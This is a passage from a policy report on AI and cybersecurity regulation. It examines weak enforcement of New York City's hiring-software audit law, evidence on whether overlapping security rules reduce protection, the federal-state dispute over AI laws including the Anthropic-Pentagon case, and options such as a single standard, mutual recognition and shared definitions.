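### Why an employer might hide an audit

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the field study began, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not explain why, and the reason may be that it had stopped using the software in the city.

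*Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may advise employers not to publish a bad result, because an applicant could use it as evidence of discrimination. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. As a hypothetical example, suppose an audit costs $20,000 and publishing it adds a 4% chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case. Auditing and publishing would then cost $100,000 on average, and an employer that cared only about money would comply if the chance of a full year's fine was above 18%. Without the risk of a lawsuit, it would comply if that chance was above about 4%. A law that requires employers to publish evidence against themselves therefore needs much stronger enforcement than one that requires a harmless form.

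Published audits may also be uninformative. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) note that the law doesn't say which data an auditor must use, and they suspect that some published audits rely on data from outside New York. Auditors are also allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The field study found that audits omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, many of them for Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for a company that sells bias audits, so they would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check these gaps in the text of the law.

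### What the official audit found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It relied on complaints, a poor method for this law because applicants rarely know that software has assessed them. The field study's researchers knew of no complaints when it was published.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 bias audits that companies had posted and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own written procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

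Complaints often failed to reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's telephone helpline, 75% went to the wrong place. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were following the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also mentions incomplete records and too few checks that the department started itself.

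These figures measure something different from the field study's 5%, because the students looked for any audit from a broad group of employers, while the department reviewed audits that companies had already published. Even among employers that had made some effort to comply, the Comptroller found many possible faults.

### Enforcement since the audit

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, route complaints correctly and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their software. These demonstrations would help with the problem of discretion, because an inspector could ask how much weight managers give the software's scores.

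WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has also gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026. Levine previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His plan for AI emphasises enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). No penalty under the hiring law seems to have become public so far.

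The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring software and other algorithmic tools affect employees. Fisher Phillips describes proposed state laws that would close the loophole for human decision-makers and let applicants sue employers and the companies that developed or sold the software. Lawsuits would reduce the need for inspectors and reach suppliers that the city can't regulate, but applicants would still need to find out that an employer had used the software.

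### How much a regulator can check

A regulator can read everything published by the handful of companies that a frontier-model law covers, but it can't do the same for thousands of employers or millions of repositories. The New York department's problems were partly with staffing and procedure, which more money can fix, but it also had no list of employers that used the software. A bigger fine does little if the regulator can't identify who should pay it. Requiring employers to register the software, even if they believe they are exempt, would give inspectors a list to start from.

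Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want Hugging Face to check each repository automatically and prompt its owner if documents are missing, as GitHub already does for security flaws in software components. This would be cheap. The automated system that Mamirov and colleagues built cost less than $0.06 per model, so grading all 2 million models with cards would cost about $120,000. But such a system checks whether a document exists and looks detailed, not whether it is true. Owners might respond by pasting in a standard paragraph, which would add to the statements about responsibility without improving any models. Programmers have also continued to use flagged models despite the site's existing warnings.

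These laws may well have failed because nobody enforced them, but neither the Hugging Face research nor the New York research compares strong enforcement with weak enforcement, or the same people before and after a law. The employers without openings in New York City are a poor comparison group, since many of them probably recruit there at other times. A better test is now possible in New York, because the study's data are public and the department has more staff than it had in 2023. Someone could check the same 391 employers for audits again, along with a similar group that hires only in other cities. If audits became more common only in New York, enforcement would be a likely reason.

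An increase in the number of audits would not show that hiring had become fairer. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that an audit of the software can show who was ranked highly but not who was offered the job.

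## Whether overlapping rules weaken security

A European bank that uses AI to score borrowers must comply with at least five sets of rules, while a hub that hosts a free AI model has hardly any AI-specific duties. People use "fragmentation" to mean both that some actors face too few rules and that others face too many, which overlap or contradict each other.

The two complaints often appear together. In CyberScoop's *AI doesn't care if it's in California or Texas. It just runs*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, argues that large companies can drift towards the most lenient US states while small ones struggle with dozens of state requirements. He wants a single federal framework to solve both problems. That might work if the framework were strict and replaced the other rules, but the two problems generally need different remedies. Imposing new duties on hubs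 and sparing the bank a duplicate audit would each address only one of them.

The argument that too many rules weaken security has four steps:

1. More authorities regulate the same organisation.
2. Its security staff spend more time on paperwork.
3. They spend less time on controls, such as limiting access, monitoring systems and keeping backups.
4. Attackers get in more often.

Kirkwood gives no figures for staff time or security to support this argument. AI laws are too new to have been studied this way, so most of the evidence comes from older cybersecurity rules.

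### How many rules overlap

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Its *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) lists 117 federal regulations, from 37 agencies, that contain cybersecurity requirements for private organisations. Eighty of them require organisations to send the government at least one of three types of report. The table shows the five sectors with the most regulations.

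| Sector | Regulations | Require incident reports | Require security plans or technical information | Require reviews or audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 22 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Financial services | 19 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Energy | 19 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Health care | 17 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Information technology | 15 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| All regulations | 117 | 48 | 52 | 25 |

GAO calls these requirements "potentially duplicative". It counted regulations that ask for the same type of report, not companies that have to file the same report twice. The transport rules cover ships, aircraft, railways and pipelines, but few companies run all four, and a hospital would not face all 17 health care regulations. However, GAO may have missed some rules in its keyword search, and it did not count state or foreign laws, so some companies face more overlap than these figures suggest.

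### Time spent on compliance

Many security chiefs in the financial sector spend between 30% and more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance, according to a council representing the sector. Its reply was one of 86 to the *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023) from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which reported the figures in its *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024).

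This is weak evidence about overlap. Organisations with complaints were more likely to answer a question about obstacles, and the summary doesn't say how many security chiefs the council heard from. The figure covers all compliance work, including work that a single well-designed rule would require. It also covers only the chiefs' own time. Dealing with regulators is part of their job, and the engineers who fix security flaws may spend much less time on it.

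For an earlier report with the same main title, *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026), GAO brought together seven industry representatives from different sectors. Three or four of them said that duplicate requirements left less time for responding to incidents or strengthening systems. One asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?" Another represented a sector that already had to report incidents to its regulator within an hour, and a planned federal rule would add a second report within 72 hours. According to CDO Magazine, GAO heard at its previous panels, which had 12 participants, that some companies faced up to seven auditors asking for the same data. These accounts are believable, but GAO recorded opinions and did not measure hours or spending.

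There is better evidence that fragmented regulation is expensive. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, into 100 topics. They measured how widely each topic was spread across agencies, then used companies' annual reports to estimate which topics mattered to each company. Their data cover 60,573 company-years (one company observed for one year).

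Companies facing more fragmentation had higher overheads, lower productivity and profits, and slower growth. Small firms were also more likely to leave their industry. Inconsistencies between agencies seemed to do more damage than repetition, and the damage was smaller when agencies wrote rules together. The study compares the same company over time, which rules out some other explanations, but it covers all kinds of federal regulation and does not measure security. It therefore supports the claim that overlapping rules use up companies' resources, but does not show that those resources come from security teams.

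### Whether controls suffer

If a security team's hours and budget were fixed, time spent on paperwork would reduce the time left for protection. But a new rule can lead a company's board to spend more on security.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) asked, "What is your view about the effectiveness of cyber-related regulations?" The survey covered 804 business leaders in 92 countries, 316 of them security chiefs, according to CoinGeek's *Cyber fraud most pervasive global threat for CEOs*. Overall, 74% gave a positive view. Respondents could choose up to three answers:

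| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Rules raise awareness of security with the board and in the organisation | 58% |
| Rules improve security or reduce cyber risks | 55% |
| Rules help secure a budget for cybersecurity | 36% |
| It is hard to make sure that outside suppliers comply | 18% |
| It is hard to understand which rules apply | 17% |
| The organisation lacks the resources or expertise to keep up with changes | 16% |

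The survey did not include "compliance takes time away from security" as a possible answer, so it could not measure how common that complaint is. In a separate question, respondents could choose up to three of the greatest challenges to resilience. Regulatory complexity was chosen by 24%, compared with 61% for rapidly changing threats and technologies, 46% for weaknesses at suppliers and 45% for a shortage of skills.

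Another survey, *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (2025), asked managers in several countries to rate the effect of cyber regulations on their business on a seven-point scale. About half rated it positive. Both large and small companies leaned positive, which is slightly surprising given how often people say regulation overwhelms small firms.

Organisations with weak security seem to find rules harder to handle. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 34% of those that rated their resilience as insufficient said they lacked the resources to keep up with regulatory changes, compared with under 10% of the highly resilient. Compliance may have used up resources that the weaker organisations needed for security, but it seems at least as likely that organisations with too few security staff struggle with both attacks and compliance.

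Companies can also substitute paperwork for protection when there is only one law. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026) draws on interviews with Croatian firms that install industrial control systems. One interviewee said that a 2018 cybersecurity law had not forced companies to change much, and expected them to get "the necessary paperwork and nothing more". Another described investors who once needed a safety analysis and went from company to company until one declared them compliant. These problems came from a lax requirement or a lax assessor, and merging several laws into one would not fix either.

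Companies can also reduce duplication themselves. *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025) suggests that a firm covered by several EU security laws could probably do one risk analysis for their overlapping requirements. The firm would still have to check where the laws differ.

### What happened to breaches

Few studies measure breaches, and those that do mostly examine what happens when a rule is added. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), Vaaler and Greenwood compared how breaches changed in states that adopted laws making companies tell people when their data has leaked with how they changed elsewhere. The data run from 2005 to 2019, according to George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024).

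Vaaler and Greenwood found that state breach notification laws had no measurable effect on the number of breaches. They suggest that inconsistent state standards may be one reason, and that a federal law might do better. But they found no rise in breaches as more states passed laws, which is some evidence against serious harm from growing overlap. Notification laws also make breaches more visible, which could hide a real fall. Other research on these laws has been more favourable, so it isn't settled that they failed.

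Two other studies provide evidence against the burden argument. New York's financial regulator added its own cybersecurity rules for firms that often already had federal regulators. *What Work?* concludes that these rules meaningfully reduced breaches, but warns that the result may not hold elsewhere. The trade magazine Power Systems Design describes research on American firms, many of which had to comply with the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, on top of American law. Breaches became less likely after the GDPR took effect in 2018, mainly because hacking and malware caused fewer of them. The researchers suggest that boards paid more attention to security and invested more in it.

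These results don't rule out harm from duplicate rules. Suppose the small firm behind the hospital's chatbot has two security engineers, who spend 80 hours a week on protection. A new security law requires 8 hours of paperwork a week but leads the firm to hire a third engineer for 40 hours, so protection rises to 112 hours. Three more laws with the same requirements then add 24 hours of paperwork, but the firm hires no one else, so protection falls to 88 hours.

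The firm is better protected under four laws than under none, but worse than it would be under one. A researcher who compared four laws with none would find an improvement but miss the 24 hours lost to duplication. With six such laws, the time spent on protection would fall to 72 hours, less than with no law at all.

A better test would remove duplicate requirements while keeping the protections. Researchers could follow companies whose regulators agree to accept one another's audits, and see whether the staff time saved goes into controls and whether breaches fall. The White House's cybersecurity office planned to try such an agreement in one industry and expected to finish the trial in 2025. No results seem to have appeared.

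### The American dispute over state AI laws

Companies now make the burden argument mainly against US state laws on AI. Kirkwood writes that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. These measures deal with many different subjects, and few companies would have to comply with all of them. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and most duties under them apply only to the largest developers. The burden argument is more plausible for a medium-sized firm that sells chatbots or hiring software in many states.

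The industry wants preemption, a federal law that would override state laws. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) presents the argument of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that different definitions, duties and enforcement standards raise companies' costs, create legal uncertainty and make new products harder to develop. The argument about cost is reasonable, and the research on federal agencies supports it, but it is not evidence that state laws have made any AI system less secure.

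The federal government has tried several ways to restrain the states:

| Date | Federal step | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, as part of a larger bill | Congress dropped it |
| December 2025 | An executive order to challenge state laws in court and threaten states' federal funding | No sign of lawsuits or withheld money by June 2026 |
| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress to override burdensome state laws | No such law so far |
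| June 2026 | A bipartisan draft bill to block state laws on AI development for three years | Harsh criticism from leading members of both parties |

The order doesn't seem to have discouraged the states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that state lawmakers, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois passed its frontier bill almost unanimously. On 1 December 2026 the trade association was still asking for "a consistent national approach" and expected more state laws in 2027, so state laws appear to remain in force for now.

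### The case for letting states experiment

CSIS finds that the main frontier laws and proposals already agree on four elements. Developers must:

- adopt a safety framework
- publish it, sometimes with sensitive parts removed
- assess the risks of their models
- take steps to reduce those risks

The laws differ more in which companies, models and harms they cover. A large developer can therefore write much of its framework once and adjust it for each state, although it still has to track different reporting deadlines and definitions. CSIS also describes a "lock-in effect", in which New York and Massachusetts moved their bills towards California's text once it was final. The draft federal bill uses the same core elements. The frontier laws are thus more uniform than the industry suggests.

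CSIS takes this as a reason to treat the states as test beds. Suppose any new design for a safety law has a 30% chance of working well. A single national law would have a 70% chance of failing. If five states each tried a different design, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 83%, and the other states could copy it.

The calculation overstates how much states can learn from one another's laws, for two reasons. The laws are not independent designs. Later bills copied California's, so several frontier laws may amount to little more than one experiment. States can also learn only if somebody measures the results. So far, bills have changed mainly in response to politics and industry objections, before anyone could see whether a provision made models safer. California, for example, dropped compulsory outside evaluation before trying it.

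Illinois may provide a better experiment, because its law requires independent audits and California's doesn't. Researchers could compare practice before and after the audits begin in 2028, but they could hardly compare the two states, because the same few developers operate in both.

### When one authority punishes what another protects

Duplicate rules waste time, but a company can usually satisfy all of them. It has a harder problem when one part of government punishes it for something that another part protects.

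Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest AI example. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

Federal courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and a parallel designation made under a different law. In August 2026 a court in California held that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills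 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations under different laws. In practice, though, they leave Anthropic with contradictory results. One court has treated the government's response as punishment for protected speech, while another has let the government exclude the company as a security risk.

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Safety rules rely on a similar ability. The EU's AI Act, for example, calls for developers of the most capable models to keep reducing the models' risks, which may mean changing a model after release. A military customer has some reason to worry about a supplier that could alter or restrict a tool during an operation. But a developer that gave up all control to reassure the Pentagon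 would find it harder to correct a dangerous fault.

The case doesn't show that overlapping rules have weakened security, because no known breach or accident resulted from the conflict. But other developers that see a competitor lose government work over limits on use may decide not to set such limits, and more frequent audits or better forms wouldn't prevent that. Only a court or Congress can settle which authority prevails.

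### One standard, mutual recognition or shared definitions

Governments could reduce duplication by adopting a single set of requirements, accepting one another's findings or agreeing on common technical standards. The Office of the National Cyber Director illustrates the first two with multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Under harmonisation, regulators agree on which forms of it are acceptable. Under mutual recognition, also called reciprocity, one regulator checks that a company uses an acceptable form, and the others accept that finding.

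#### A single standard

A single standard saves companies the most work. It can also help where security depends on the weakest link, by raising the minimum in places that had no rules. Its effect on security depends on how strict it is and whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. California could demand more than a federal floor, but not more than a federal ceiling. Much of the industry wants something closer to a ceiling, because companies would still face different rules in different states if states could add their own requirements.

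A ceiling could easily end up low. CSIS describes the measures that now have the widest support as a "minimum common denominator", and lawmakers have already removed stricter provisions from state bills because of industry opposition. Companies may also find it easier to influence one regulator than many. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that companies facing more fragmentation spent less on lobbying, probably because it was less clear where to direct their efforts. Having several regulators, though wasteful, may therefore provide some protection against capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator.

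A single standard can also spread the same mistake to every jurisdiction. If they all required the same test of medical chatbots, and that test missed a dangerous error about chest pain, there would be no regulator with a different test to catch it. This matters more for AI than for passwords, because experts know much less about which AI tests predict harm. A law that expires after a few years, like the three-year override in the draft federal bill, would limit the damage, but developers could release many models before it expired.

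#### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition lets each jurisdiction keep its own law and spares companies repeated audits. The hospital's supplier could have its chatbot's security tested in France, and a Californian authority could accept the result. But the most lenient assessor could then decide what passes everywhere. The Croatian investors who kept looking until somebody declared them compliant would have had even more reason to do so if every country had accepted the certificate. Regulators can limit this risk by recognising only findings on requirements they have already harmonised, and by repeating a sample of one another's tests.

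#### Shared technical standards

Many of the organisations that answered the White House's inquiry praised the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. A company can use such a guide to organise its evidence once and show the relevant parts to each regulator. But adopting a framework doesn't guarantee good security. The telecoms company Verizon pointed out in its response that some companies use NIST's framework thoroughly and others only minimally. Late standards can also delay the laws that depend on them, as with the EU's high-risk AI rules.

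Shared definitions and forms look like the safest first step. They would reduce inconsistency, which seems to cost companies more than repetition, without lowering any jurisdiction's requirements. California, New York and the EU could accept the same AI incident form while keeping their own deadlines and thresholds. A developer would then write one account of a stolen model and send it to whichever authorities required it.

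Efforts to align US cybersecurity rules have been slow. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security recommended model definitions and timelines for reporting cyber incidents. According to GAO, the department had not reported any progress on these recommendations by May 2026, and a forum where regulators discussed aligning their rules had been inactive since late 2024.
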